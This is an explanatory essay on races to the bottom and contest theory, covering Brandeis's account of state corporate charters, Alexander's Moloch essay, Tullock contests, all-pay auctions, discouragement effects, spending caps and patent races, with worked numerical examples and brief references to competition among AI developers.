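# When competitive races destroy other values

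## What a race to the bottom is, and what decides how far it goes

A race to the bottom is a competition in which each rival's best response to the others is to give up more of something they all value. All of them lose it, and none gains a lasting advantage. The phrase usually describes governments that loosen their rules to attract business, but the same pattern occurs among firms, armies, students and animals. Most competition does not work this way. When bakers compete on price and quality, their customers get cheaper and better bread, and nobody misses the worse bread it replaces. The two kinds of competition are hard to tell apart before the damage is done.

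Economists call the general case a contest, meaning a competition in which rivals spend something they cannot recover for a better chance at a prize. Effort is what they spend, including money, time, and any care or safety they give up to win. The prize is what the winner gains over the loser, measured in the same units as effort. The other good is anything of value outside the contest that shrinks when rivals give up resources or care to win.

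At a football match where everyone is seated, one spectator stands up to see better. The prize is a better view than the neighbours have, the effort is the strain of standing for an hour, and the other good is the comfort of a seat. The people behind can see less, so they stand too, and so do the people behind them. Soon everyone is standing, with sore legs and roughly the view they had at the start.

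The crowd stays standing because standing is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no rival gains by changing its own choice alone. Anyone who sits down alone sees only backs. A seated crowd is not an equilibrium if standing alone gives a good enough view, so people stand up even though everyone would prefer that all stay seated. Standing also creates an externality, which is a harm that one rival's choice does to others. The first spectator to stand accepts tired legs for a better view but also blocks the view of the people behind, and that harm plays no part in the decision to stand.

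### The traffic in company charters

The idea became famous through American company law. A company in the United States gets its charter, the grant that gives it legal existence, from one state and may then do business in others. For much of the nineteenth century, states granted charters on strict terms, which Brandeis (1933) listed in *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis*. New York capped a business corporation's capital at $2,000,000 until 1881, and Massachusetts capped a manufacturer's at $500,000 until 1871. States commonly limited a company's purposes, debts and lifespan. They also gave it no power to own shares in other companies, which made holding companies impossible.

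In 1931, Florida passed a law that charged retailers a licence fee of $5 for a single store and more per store as a chain grew. Thirteen corporations sued. Roberts (1933) wrote the Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Liggett Co. v. Lee*, which left the graduated fee in place and struck down only the extra charge on chains with stores in more than one county. Justice Louis Brandeis would have upheld that charge too. To show why a state might want to restrain large companies, he described how the states had stopped restraining them.

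New Jersey was the first state to give companies a general power to own each other's shares, and companies began leaving New York to incorporate there. New York removed its ceiling on capital in 1890, but this was not enough. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on the New Jersey act, arguing that the company would otherwise get one from New Jersey. New York loosened its law again later that year and in 1901, and Massachusetts loosened its own in 1903. New Jersey chartered 1,336 corporations in the first seven months of 1899, with authorized capital of more than two billion dollars. By 1904 the country's seven largest trusts all had New Jersey charters.

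In the terms above, the states were the rivals and the prize was the revenue from charters, along with some control over the companies that took them. The effort consisted of safeguards given up. There was an externality too, and a large one, since a company could take a New Jersey charter and do all its business elsewhere, so that much of the cost of a lax charter fell on people who had no vote in New Jersey. Brandeis thought that the leading states had never stopped believing in their limits. They dropped them because they had come to see it as futile to insist. "The race was one not of diligence but of laxity," he wrote. (The name "race to the bottom" came later.)

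This is strong evidence about New York, where the order of events fits and the governor gave the reason himself. It is weaker evidence that states in general slid towards having no limits at all. The states moved over decades. Pennsylvania kept its ceilings until 1905 and Missouri until 1927, and Texas still had one for certain corporations when Brandeis wrote. A state could also lose business by being too lax. Brandeis recorded in a footnote that the bargain terms of Arizona and South Dakota drew "wildcat corporations", that investors grew wary of any company chartered there, and that both states then lost favour with incorporators. A state that wanted the charter trade had to stay respectable enough for investors, which limited how far the race could go.

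People also disagree about whether the limits were worth keeping. Brandeis blamed their removal for a concentration of power in which some 200 corporations directly controlled about a quarter of the national wealth. Defenders of competition between jurisdictions answer that the states were racing to the top, because companies and investors pick the more efficient rules. The history of the charters shows that rivalry made the states give up their limits, but it isn't enough on its own to show whether the loss was bad. That depends on what the limits were worth, which has to be judged separately in every case of this kind.

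### Alexander's general claim

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) turned the pattern into a claim about competition in general. Moloch is an ancient god to whom, by tradition, parents sacrificed their children. Alexander borrowed the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg for the force that keeps a system going when everyone inside it hates it. He argues that rivals competing for some advantage get a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing another value. Those who take the chance prosper, and those who refuse die out. Once everyone left has made the sacrifice, the rivals have the same relative standing as before, but all are worse off. This repeats with each new chance until no value remains that anyone could trade for an advantage.

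Alexander's clearest illustration is an island of rats. The first arrivals have plenty of food and time to make art. They breed until the island holds as many rats as it can feed, and after that some of each generation starve. A sect that gives up art to forage loses fewer members than the rest. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it goes extinct. Alexander applies the same logic to a garment maker who would like to pay his workers more but would lose customers to a cheaper rival if he did, and to governments that cut taxes and regulations to attract business.

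This claim is conditional, though the essay's tone can make it sound like a law of nature. It holds only when competitors can gain a real advantage by sacrificing a value, and when competition is intense enough to eliminate those who refuse. Alexander himself classes four of his fourteen examples, including weak statistics in science and corporate welfare in government, as too mild to reduce anyone to subsistence. He also names four things that have so far held the process back. Resources are sometimes abundant. Bodies have limits, so past a certain point cruelty to a slave yields no more work. Some competitions reward the winner for serving people's values, as when a coffee grower must please drinkers and attract pickers. People can also coordinate, through governments or through informal means, such as students shunning cheats.

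His examples are less alike than the single mechanism suggests. He puts arms races among the ten intense cases, where those who keep any of their other values are supposed to die out. By his own figures, though, large countries spend between 5% and 30% of their budgets on defence. That may be a great waste, but it leaves at least 70% for schools, roads and everything else, whereas the rats lose all their art. Countries at the low end of the range have not vanished, either. In the dollar auction, another of his cases, odd rules can lead bidders to pay $10 for a one-dollar bill. That is far more than the prize is worth, but a bidder who overpays by nine dollars may still have a comfortable life.

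So the general claim can't be used to predict what a particular competition will do. We have to examine the conditions, which critics of the essay have mostly done too. The reply *Moloch* focuses on whether a competitor can win on one value alone or needs a minimum of several, and *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* focuses on what happens if people are 95% selfish rather than completely selfish.

### Two rivals with 100 units each

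A small example makes the conditions easier to handle. Two rivals hold 100 units of resources each. Every unit a rival keeps is worth 1 to it, and the kept units stand for the other good. The prize is worth V. A rival that puts in effort x and wins with probability p can expect

p × V + (100 − x).

If two equally strong competitors put in equal effort, each wins half the time, however much effort that is. Any equal cut in effort therefore leaves both better off, but each decides separately how much to put in.

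Suppose V is 60 and each rival can either hold back or spend 20. If only one spends, it wins nine times in ten. The table shows each rival's expected payoff, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B spends 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 130, 130 | 106, 134 |
| **A spends 20** | 134, 106 | 110, 110 |

A does better by spending whether B holds back (134 against 130) or spends (110 against 106). The same is true for B, so both spend, and each ends with 110 when it could have had 130 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the simplest form of a race to the bottom.

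If a lone spender instead wins eight times in ten, there is no race, even though the rivals' motives and the prize are unchanged. Spending alone then brings 48 + 80 = 128, which is less than the 130 from mutual restraint. A rival facing a spender also does better by holding back, which brings 112 rather than 110. Both therefore keep their 100 units. Spending 20 units for a prize of 60 is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 33⅓ percentage points, and an increase from 50% to 80% is only 30.

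### Some of it, the whole prize, or everything

People who warn of a race to the bottom often run together three outcomes that the example keeps apart.

In the mildest case, the rivals lose some of the other good. Suppose V is 60 and each rival puts in 15 of its 100 units. Together they put in 30, half the value of the prize. Each keeps 85 units and can expect 30 from the prize, for a total of 115. That is less than the 130 each would have had if both had held back, but more than the 100 each would have had with no prize to fight over.

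Full spending of the prize means that the rivals' total effort equals the prize's value. With V still at 60, each rival puts in 30 and can expect to end with 100, made up of 30 in expected winnings and the 70 it held back. That is what it started with, so the contest has cancelled the whole benefit of the prize. Yet 70 of every 100 units were never spent on the contest, so even a completely wasteful contest can leave most of the other good intact.

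Total consumption is the outcome in the rat story, where every rival puts in everything it has and nothing remains for the other good. This can happen even when the rivals' total effort is less than the value of the prize. Suppose the prize, V, is 400 and two rivals each put in all 100 of their units. Their total effort of 200 is only half the prize, and each can expect 200, twice what it started with. Each could have expected 300 if both had held back. Both rivals still gain from the contest, but nothing is left for the other good. If the units they could have kept stood for something that outsiders also need, such as clean water or safe products, the rivals' gain would not help those outsiders.

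In equilibrium, rivals who calculate correctly will not, on average, put in more total effort than the prize, V, is worth. Each can stay out and keep its 100 units, so neither will choose a course that leaves it expecting less than that. Together, then, they must expect at least 200. Their combined expectation is V + 200 minus their average total effort, so that effort cannot exceed V. With a prize of 60, total consumption is therefore impossible, since it would take 200 units of effort. It becomes possible only when the prize is worth at least 200, or when a rival that stays out can no longer keep what it has.

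Rivals can overshoot the ceiling. In a dollar auction, the money already bid is gone and each further bid can look better than walking away with a loss, so the total climbs past anything the bidders would have agreed to at the start. A more serious exception arises when a rival that stays out loses its 100 units anyway, because the winner takes them or because customers and investors leave. Holding back is then no longer safe, and the ceiling rises. The rats that went on making art were in that position, whereas a spectator who stays seated can still come back next week.

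Whether the rivals are states selling charters or companies building AI, how far a competition goes depends on five things: how much winning depends on effort; how evenly matched the rivals are; what the prize and the effort itself are worth to them; whether they can trade away the other good for an advantage, and who bears its loss; and whether those who hold back disappear over time.

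## How much does winning depend on effort?

In the two-rival example, a race began when a lone spender would win nine times in ten, but not when a lone spender would win only eight times in ten. To analyze other cases, we need a rule that turns any set of efforts into chances of winning. The best-known rule comes from the economist Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980). Rent seeking means spending resources to capture wealth that already exists, as when firms lobby for a monopoly. Tullock wanted to know how much of that wealth rivals use up in competing for it.

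In its simplest form his contest is a raffle. Every unit of effort buys a ticket, and a rival who holds 30 of the 40 tickets wins three times in four. The general rule raises each effort to a power, r, before comparing them:

chance that rival i wins = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

The power r is the contest's decisiveness, or how sharply a small lead in effort raises the chance of winning. At r = 0 effort makes no difference and the winner is picked at random. At r = 1 the contest is the raffle. With two rivals, the odds in favour of the first are (x₁/x₂)ʳ, so a rival who puts in twice the other's effort has odds of 2 to 1 at r = 1, 4 to 1 at r = 2 and 1,024 to 1 at r = 10. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, describe a contest with a higher r as less noisy. Luck, capricious judges and events nobody controls all lower r.

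### The equilibrium, step by step

Take one rival with effort x, and let S stand for the others' efforts, each raised to the power r and then added together. The rival wins with chance p = xʳ/(xʳ + S), and someone else wins with chance 1 − p = S/(xʳ + S). Differentiating p shows how much one more unit of effort adds to it:

r × xʳ⁻¹ × S / (xʳ + S)² = r × p × (1 − p) / x

Multiplying this by V gives what the extra unit is worth. Its cost is 1, because the rival could have kept it. A rival adds effort while the gain exceeds 1 and cuts back when the gain is smaller, so it settles where the two are equal:

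x = r × p × (1 − p) × V

Equally strong rivals all settle on the same effort, so each wins with chance 1/n, where n is the number of rivals. Putting 1/n in place of p gives

x = r(n − 1)V / n²

Effort rises in proportion to the prize, V, and to decisiveness, r, because r is the percentage by which 1% more effort improves a rival's odds. Effort is also multiplied by (n − 1)/n², which is 1/n times (n − 1)/n. The 1/n arises because a rival with a small share of the chances gains little by enlarging it by 1%. The (n − 1)/n arises because a rival can only take chances from others, and some of its new tickets compete with its own old ones. For r = 1 this is the only equilibrium, as Sheremeta (2013) notes in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*.

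With two rivals, the formula simplifies to rV/4. The table applies it to a prize of 100 and rivals who hold 100 units each. The last column gives the prize at which both rivals would put in all 100 units.

| r | Chance of winning with double the other's effort | Effort of each rival | Share of the prize spent in total | Units each rival keeps | Prize needed for total consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
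| 0.1 | 52% | 2.5 | 5% | 97.5 | 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 12.5 | 25% | 87.5 | 800 |
| 1 | 67% | 25 | 50% | 75 | 400 |
| 1.5 | 74% | 37.5 | 75% | 62.5 | 267 |
| 2 | 80% | 50 | 100% | 50 | 200 |

At r = 0.1 the outcome is almost random, and the rivals lose very little. At r = 2 they together spend the full value of the prize, yet each still has half of its resources. Decisiveness therefore determines only the share of the prize's value that goes into the fight. How much of the other good survives also depends on the size of the prize relative to the rivals' resources. In the earlier examples with a prize of 60, each rival put in 15 units at r = 1 and 30 at r = 2.

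### More rivals

Adding rivals raises total spending but lowers what each rival spends, so a crowded contest can be very wasteful and still leave each competitor's other good nearly intact. With r = 1 and a prize of 100, two rivals spend 25 each, or 50 together. Five spend 16 each, or 80 together. Ten spend 9 each, or 90 together, which is nine tenths of the prize, although each keeps 91 of its 100 units. The prize would have to be worth about 1,111 for ten rivals to spend everything, compared with 400 for two.

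This assumes that the prize and r both stay the same as rivals join. A small rise in r matters more when there are many rivals. With n rivals, total effort is r(n − 1)/n times the prize, so it equals the full prize when r is 2 for two rivals, 1.5 for three, and about 1.11 for ten.

Spending the full prize isn't always a loss to society. Tullock had in mind fights over a fixed sum, but firms racing for a patent also produce research. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2019), in *Productive and Unproductive Competition*, compared the prize V with the value T that society places on the result, in a contest that may end with no winner. A firm's extra research makes a discovery more likely, which benefits everyone, but it also lowers the other firm's chance of winning, which benefits only the firm doing the research. They found that firms put in too much effort when T is no larger than V, and even when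 T is somewhat larger. Firms put in too little only when T is much larger than V.

### When the highest effort always wins

With two rivals, the formula stops working above r = 2. At r = 3 and a prize of 100, it gives an effort of 75 each. Each rival could then expect to end up with 75 units, 50 from the prize and 25 kept, compared with 100 if it stayed out. So at least one would rather stay out. But the other could then win with a token effort, and the first would do better by coming back with slightly more.

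No fixed pair of efforts is stable, so in equilibrium each rival uses a mixed strategy, picking its effort at random with odds that leave neither able to gain by switching. Michael Baye, Dan Kovenock and Casper de Vries worked out this case in 1994. On average, total effort still cannot exceed the value of the prize.

As r grows without limit, the contest approaches an all-pay auction, where the highest effort is certain to win and the losers get nothing back. With two equal rivals and a prize of 100, the equilibrium is for each to pick an effort at random between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. Against such a rival, an effort of 30 wins 30% of the time, so it brings in 30 on average, equal to the effort put in. The same is true of every other effort in the range, so neither rival can do better than pick at random too.

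In the all-pay auction, each rival spends 50 on average and together they average 100, the same as at r = 2. But at r = 2 both rivals spend exactly 50, whereas in the all-pay auction spending varies, and one may spend 95 and lose. Half the time, the two together spend more than the prize is worth, even though neither has made a mistake. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) studies contests in which each rival directly chooses the spread of its possible results. It shows that, for a broad class of costs, more unequal prizes raise average output and also make it riskier.

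The all-pay auction suggests that competition for rank does not by itself push everyone to the limit. The smallest lead decides everything in that auction, yet when a rival can stay out and keep its 100 units, it spends half of them on average for a prize of 100. Some writers have concluded that competition for rank must draw out maximum effort. Arnsperger and De Villé (2002), in *Can competition ever be fair?*, imagine a race in which the winner takes a large reward and every other runner gets too little to live on. They argue that every runner then acquires a maximal will to win and can no longer choose between effort and leisure. Their argument depends mainly on the assumption that losers cannot survive, which makes the prize as large as a livelihood. Once the prize reaches 200, two rivals with 100 units each do put in everything at any r of 2 or more.

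### Counting the gap instead of the ratio

Under Tullock's rule, a competitor who puts in nothing is certain to lose to a rival who puts in any amount, however small, so it can never be an equilibrium for both to put in nothing. This fits a raffle but fits other competitions badly, since a country with no army is not always conquered by a neighbour with a very small one.

Jack Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in 1989, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the efforts:

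chance that the first rival wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x₁ − x₂)))

Here e is about 2.718, and k sets how decisive effort is. If k is 0.03, a contestant who leads by 20 units of effort wins 65% of the time, whether the efforts are 20 and 0 or 70 and 50. Under Tullock's rule with r = 1, the leader wins every time if the efforts are 20 and 0, but 58% of the time if they are 70 and 50.

When rivals make equal efforts, the first unit of lead adds about k/4 to the chance of winning, so it is worth about kV/4. If that is less than 1, no lead is worth the effort, and neither rival makes any. If it is more than 1, each rival keeps trying to get ahead until their resources run out, unless one gives up. Suppose the prize is 400 and each rival has 100 units of resources. If a lead of 20 units wins 54.5% of the time, both rivals keep all their units. If the same lead wins 60% of the time, both use all of them.

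A small rise in decisiveness can take this kind of contest from no loss to total loss, whereas under Tullock's rule the losses grow smoothly. Forecasting a real competition therefore requires knowing which rule fits it better, and that is often hard to tell.

### What people do in the laboratory

Outsiders can rarely see how much effort rivals put into real contests. In wars, patent races and lobbying, they often see only who won, as Chowdhury and colleagues point out. Most tests of the theory are therefore done in laboratories. The standard survey is *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2015).

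The usual experiment is a raffle, first run by Edward Millner and Michael Pratt in 1989. They paired participants, changed the pairs each round, and let both sides bid for an $8 prize. The equilibrium bid was $2 each, but participants bid significantly more on average. Sheremeta gathered 30 studies of this design and found significant overspending in 28 of them. Median spending was 72% above equilibrium, which means two rivals together spent 86% of the prize instead of 50%. Overspending ranged from 10% to 256% across the 28 studies, and in several of them participants lost money on average.

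Overspending grows with the number of rivals. In an experiment by Wooyoung Lim and colleagues, which Sheremeta describes, groups of two spent 30% more than theory predicts, groups of four 61% more and groups of nine 230% more. Their total spending was about 65%, 121% and 293% of the prize, respectively. The ceiling on total effort holds only if rivals calculate correctly, which these players did not do.

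People overspend partly by mistake, which experimenters can detect by varying participants' budgets. With four players and a prize of 120, equilibrium effort is 22.5. Sheremeta gave some participants 60 units each and others 40, which should have made no difference. The first group spent 29.3 on average and the second 21.0, as one would expect if some participants were choosing almost at random. In both studies that found no overspending, budgets were small compared with the prize.

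Players who overspend by mistake also lose little. If one player spends 25 in the raffle for a prize of 100, the other can expect a net gain of 25 by spending the same amount and about 17 by spending 50. Some people also seem to like winning for its own sake. In another experiment, Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, and more than 40% of participants still paid for a chance to win it.

People overspend somewhat less with practice. Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reanalysed the data from the 30 studies and found more overspending among people who played only once than among those who played repeatedly. They warn that the pooled data come from five Western countries and that they could not weight the studies by size. In an experiment by Sylwestrzak (2025), groups spent more than predicted in all four versions of the contest, though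 their spending fell over the rounds. Communication reduces spending far more than practice does. In experiments that Sheremeta reviewed, two rivals who could communicate usually agreed on efforts close to zero.

Results for other kinds of contest are less uniform. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, people overspend in all-pay auctions with more than two bidders but not always in those with two. Bidders also tend to bid either high or low, whereas in theory every amount should be equally likely when there are two bidders. In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), an experiment with two rounds of bidding, participants' total bids exceeded the prize about 10% of the time, which should never happen in equilibrium. That fits the sunk-cost effect, people's tendency to carry on because of what they have already spent, and resembles what happens in the dollar auction.

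The formula is more reliable for comparing effort in two contests than for predicting the amount in either. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that most predictions about how effort changes with the conditions hold up, even though participants exert more effort than the theory predicts. These experiments don't tell us much about total consumption, though, since no participant stood to lose a livelihood.

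### Tullock's puzzle

Outside the laboratory, by contrast, Tullock noticed that lobbyists and campaign donors spend very little compared with the value of the favours they seem to be buying. Suppose that two firms compete for a government favour worth $1 billion. At r = 1, they should spend $500 million between them. If they spend only $5 million, the formula gives an r of 0.01. At that value, spending twice as much as its rival would raise a firm's chance of success from 50% to less than 50.2%.

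Campaign money may buy little influence, since legislators also answer to voters and parties. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued that most American campaign contributions are a way for individuals to take part in politics rather than an investment. If so, decisiveness is low and the contest is mild.

In other explanations, the prize is smaller than it looks. A tariff protects every firm in an industry, so each has a reason to let the others pay for the lobbying. Tullock suggested that politicians cannot hand over cash openly without angering voters, so they give favours in roundabout forms that are worth much less to the recipient than they cost the public. An established lobby may also be so much stronger than its challengers that few of them try (see the next section).

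Another possible explanation is that the effort is large but partly hidden. Published figures leave out executives' time, jobs for former officials, and factories that a company keeps open in politically useful districts. This explanation matters most for judging a race to the bottom, because low recorded spending is reassuring only if the records cover most of what the competitors give up.

The laboratory results don't settle the puzzle. Experimenters choose r and the prize, and they usually give participants the money to bid with. Sheremeta reports that people spend less when they have earned the money. Overspending in raffles is compatible with low political spending if spending affects who wins much less in politics than in a raffle.

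### Estimating decisiveness in a real case

The direct way to estimate r is to compare efforts with results. Between two equally strong rivals, the logarithm of the odds of winning equals r times the logarithm of the ratio of their efforts, so with records of many contests, r is the slope of the line relating the two logarithms. For a rough estimate, one effort ratio is enough. If the side that puts in twice as much effort wins two times in three, r is about 1, and if it wins four times in five, r is about 2.

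The bigger spender may be winning for reasons other than its spending. A stronger rival often has more to spend, and a rival may spend more when it already expects to win. Either would make r look higher than it is. In the charter trade, for example, New Jersey had the laxest terms and ended up with all seven of the largest trusts, which looks like very high decisiveness, but it was also the first state to offer those terms.

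Comparing contests with different amounts at stake can also show whether the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts or the gap between them. Suppose that 20 units of effort against 10 wins 67% of the time. If 40 against 20 still wins 67%, the ratio matters. If it wins 80%, the gap matters and Hirshleifer's rule fits better.

When contest results are scarce, analysts can estimate r from effort. With two rivals, r = 4x/V, where x is what each rival spends and V is the value of the prize. If two firms each spend 25 on a prize of 100, r is 1, but the same spending would also fit an r of 2 and a prize of 50. Effort alone gives only the product of r and V, so analysts need another source for one of them. *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (2026), a paper on statistical method, fixes r at 1 and treats the prize's value to each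 contestant as the unknown. Estimating r from effort also assumes that the rivals are in equilibrium. In a typical laboratory raffle with 72% overspending, the estimate would be 1.72 when the true value is 1.

Underestimating r can do more harm than the figures suggest. An analyst who believes r is 1 will expect two rivals fighting over a prize of 300 to spend 75 units each and keep 25. If r is really 2, they will keep nothing. The rivals would then give up much more than forecast, but the analyst could easily blame this on a larger prize or irrational competitors.

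The rivals can also be wrong about r, and this mistake is harder to see. Suppose both believe r is 2 when it is 1, and the prize is 100. Each spends 50 instead of 25 and wins half the time, as it expected. To find the mistake, one of them would have to halve its effort and discover that it still won one time in three, rather than the one time in five it expected. Neither will try this if it is afraid of falling behind.

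A rival may also overrate only its own effort. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, find that increasing this overconfidence raises effort when it is mild relative to the number of players and lowers effort when it is strong. Extra effort matters most when a rival thinks its chance is near even. With many rivals, each one's chance starts well below even, so overconfidence has more room to raise effort. If two rivals in a raffle for 100 each count their own effort double, each thinks it is the favourite and spends 22 units instead of 25. Ten rivals who make the same mistake spend about 15 each instead of 9, or 149 units in total for a prize of 100.

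## How evenly matched are the rivals?

The formulas so far assume that equal effort gives each rival an equal chance of winning, but real rivals are seldom so evenly matched. A large firm may get more out of an hour of research than a small one, and an established lobby may get more out of a dollar than a new one. When one side is clearly stronger, both sides often put in less effort, which economists call the discouragement effect. This drop in effort can protect the other good without any agreement between the rivals, but only under certain conditions.

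In the raffle, let each unit of the stronger rival's effort buy a tickets, while each unit of the weaker rival's effort buys one. An extra 1% of effort still improves either rival's odds by 1%, so each still settles on an effort of p × (1 − p) × V. That product is the same for both, because one rival's chance of winning is the other's chance of losing. They therefore spend equal amounts, the stronger wins with chance a/(1 + a), and each spends

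x = aV / (1 + a)²

The table applies this to a prize of 100 and rivals with 100 units each.

| a | Chance that the stronger rival wins | Effort of each rival | Total effort | Prize needed for total consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 50 | 400 |
| 4 | 80% | 16 | 32 | 625 |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 18 | 1,111 |

The stronger rival relaxes too. Suppose a is 4 and both start by spending 25, so that the stronger rival wins 80% of the time. If it cuts its effort to 18.75, its chance falls to 75%. It loses 5 in expected winnings but saves 6.25, so it gains from easing off even if the weaker rival changes nothing. The weaker rival has more reason to cut back. Against 100 tickets, even its first unit of effort gives it less than a 1% chance at a prize of 100, so it would rather spend nothing. Each then adjusts to the other until both spend 16. Similarly, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's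 model of AI developers, a team with a large enough lead can be careful and still win.

### How general is the effect?

Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, compared the standard two-player models and found that this model is a special case. Apart from its close variants, they knew of no other widely used model in which both sides reduce their effort. More often, one side's effort rises as the other's falls, and total effort can rise or fall.

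The result also depends on how the rivals become unequal. In a raffle where the prize is worth V₁ to one rival and V₂ to the other, total effort is V₁V₂/(V₁ + V₂). If both value the prize at 100, total effort is 50. If one rival's valuation falls to 50, the total drops to about 33. If it rises to 200 instead, the rivals are just as unequal, but the total increases to about 67. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, gives the usual view more support, finding discouragement effects across a large family of contests with an element of luck.

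Experiments support half of the prediction. March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, had people of differing ability compete in raffles. Participants spent less against a stronger opponent than against an equal, but just as much against a weaker one. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) also reports results for weaker contestants that fit the theory. In sport the evidence is mixed. Drugov and Ryvkin review studies in which golfers and chess players do worse when a superstar takes part, while sprinters and swimmers do better. A forecaster can therefore be more confident that the weaker side will hold back than that the stronger side will.

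### Unequal stakes

In the all-pay auction, where the highest effort always wins, a difference in stakes has a larger effect. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to one side and 25 to the other. The low-stakes side will never spend more than 25, so the high-stakes side could make sure of winning by spending just over 25, for a gain of almost 75. In equilibrium it picks an effort at random between 0 and 25, which averages 12.5 and also leaves it with a gain of 75. The low-stakes side stays out three times in four and otherwise picks from the same range, so it averages about 3.1. Together they spend

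V₂(V₁ + V₂) / 2V₁ = 25 × 125 / 200 ≈ 15.6

If both sides valued the prize at 100, they would spend a total of 100, and if both valued it at 25, they would spend 25. Raising only one side's stake from 25 to 100 lowers the total from 25 to 15.6. In the raffle, the same change raises the total from 12.5 to 20, because the weaker side still has a fair chance of winning by luck and so gives up less readily.

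Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used unequal stakes to explain why so few groups lobby actively and why they spend so little compared with what they might win. This partly answers Tullock's puzzle, but it explains the extreme cases only if the stakes are very unequal. If lobbies spend a total of only $5 million on a favour worth $1 billion to the strongest of them, the favour would have to be worth only about $10 million to that lobby's nearest rival.

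### When a cap raises the total

Che and Gale showed in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998) that limiting what each side may spend, in order to reduce waste, can instead raise total spending when the sides are unequal. The table gives total spending in the all-pay auction under different caps.

| Cap on each side | Both value the prize at 100 | One values it at 100, the other at 25 |
|---|---|---|
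| None | 100 | 15.6 |
| 20 | 40 | 15.6 |
| 12 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

Without a cap, the low-stakes side usually stays out because its opponent can outspend it. With a cap of 12, its opponent can at most match it. Spending 12 then gives the low-stakes side an even chance at a prize worth 25. That chance is worth 12.5 on average, more than it spends, so it always competes. Both sides spend the full 12, and the high-stakes side's chance of winning falls from 87.5% to 50%.

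A cap of 20 changes nothing in the unequal contest, because the low-stakes side won't regularly pay 20 for an even chance at 25. With these stakes, any cap between about 7.8 and 12.5 raises total spending, and a lower cap reduces it. A low cap can also attract more lobbies. Suppose a third lobby values the prize at 24. Without a cap it stays out, since only the two sides with the highest stakes bid. With a cap of 7, those two would spend 14 between them, but the third now finds it worthwhile to join, which raises the total to 21.

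Economists dispute how much this matters in practice. In *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002) found that a lower cap sometimes increases actual spending but always reduces expected total spending. In a reply to critics, Che and Gale (2006) discuss a proof by Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein that a cap has no effect unless it is rigid. If a lobby can exceed the limit at a modest extra cost, the stronger side keeps its advantage. Inflation-adjusted spending on American congressional campaigns doubled between 1976 and 1992, after Congress had limited contributions. Che and Gale say this is consistent with their theory but does not prove it, because much else changed in those years and donors had ways around the limits.

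### When a lead ends a race

In a race that lasts for months or years, rivals can watch each other and quit. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines how large a lead must be to make the other side give up. In its first model, one firm starts research slightly before the other, and each firm's chance of making a discovery at any moment depends only on how long it has been doing research. A firm working alone would make a profit, but if both carried on until the discovery, both would expect a loss.

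Even a tiny head start is then enough to end the race. The later firm has no way to overtake the earlier one in experience, so the earlier firm will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. From then on the earlier firm has no reason to quit, and the later firm must quit because it still faces a loss. Both firms can foresee this, so the later firm drops out at the beginning, even though it might have had almost as good a chance of making the discovery.

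The result changes when research has several stages, because a firm that is behind can leapfrog its rival by finishing a stage first. For example, a patent worth 100 might take two breakthroughs. The first costs each firm 18 a year and takes 2.5 years on average. The second costs 20 a year and takes two years on average. A firm's chance of a breakthrough at any moment doesn't depend on how long it has been trying.

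A firm that is alone in the second stage can expect to gain 60, which is the prize minus two years of costs. If its competitor catches up, each can expect only 30. The competitor, still in the first stage, would have to spend 20 on average for a 44% chance of catching up. That chance is worth about 13, so the competitor quits. Before either firm has made the first breakthrough, each spends 22.5 on average for an even chance at a position worth 60, and so expects to gain 7.5. Both therefore compete hard in the first stage, and the race ends with the first breakthrough. If neither firm ever quit, each would lose 2.5 on average.

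Secrecy can also keep a race going. When firms learn of each other's efforts only after a delay, a firm that is behind can catch up before the leader responds. Fudenberg and colleagues found that as the delay approaches zero, a tiny head start becomes decisive again.

In the raffle, a leader who has driven out the competition relaxes, but in other contests the leader may not. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) showed that the winner often behaves exactly as if it were running alone. A rival affects the winner's effort only in the first stage, if at all. How much of the other good survives then depends on how much the winner would have given up without a rival. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they added luck to the race and found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both work harder as the gap narrows.

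Because a lead discourages others, rivals may also fight harder to get one. *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (2019) studies contests in which some players see what others have already spent. Early players spend more to discourage later ones, who cut back, but by less than the early players add. Each further disclosure therefore raises total spending. Much of the damage in a race may therefore happen before anyone has a clear lead.

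### Leads that do not protect the other good

The discouragement effect can lead a laggard to put in less effort, but a laggard may also take more risk. Suppose a contestant is 20 points behind with one round left. The safe option gives either side 10 points. A risky option gives 40 points one time in four and nothing otherwise, so it also averages 10. If the leader plays safe, the laggard is certain to lose by playing safe too, but wins one time in four by gambling. When the gamble is skipping safety tests, outsiders may bear much of the harm if it fails, so a wider gap can make things worse for them.

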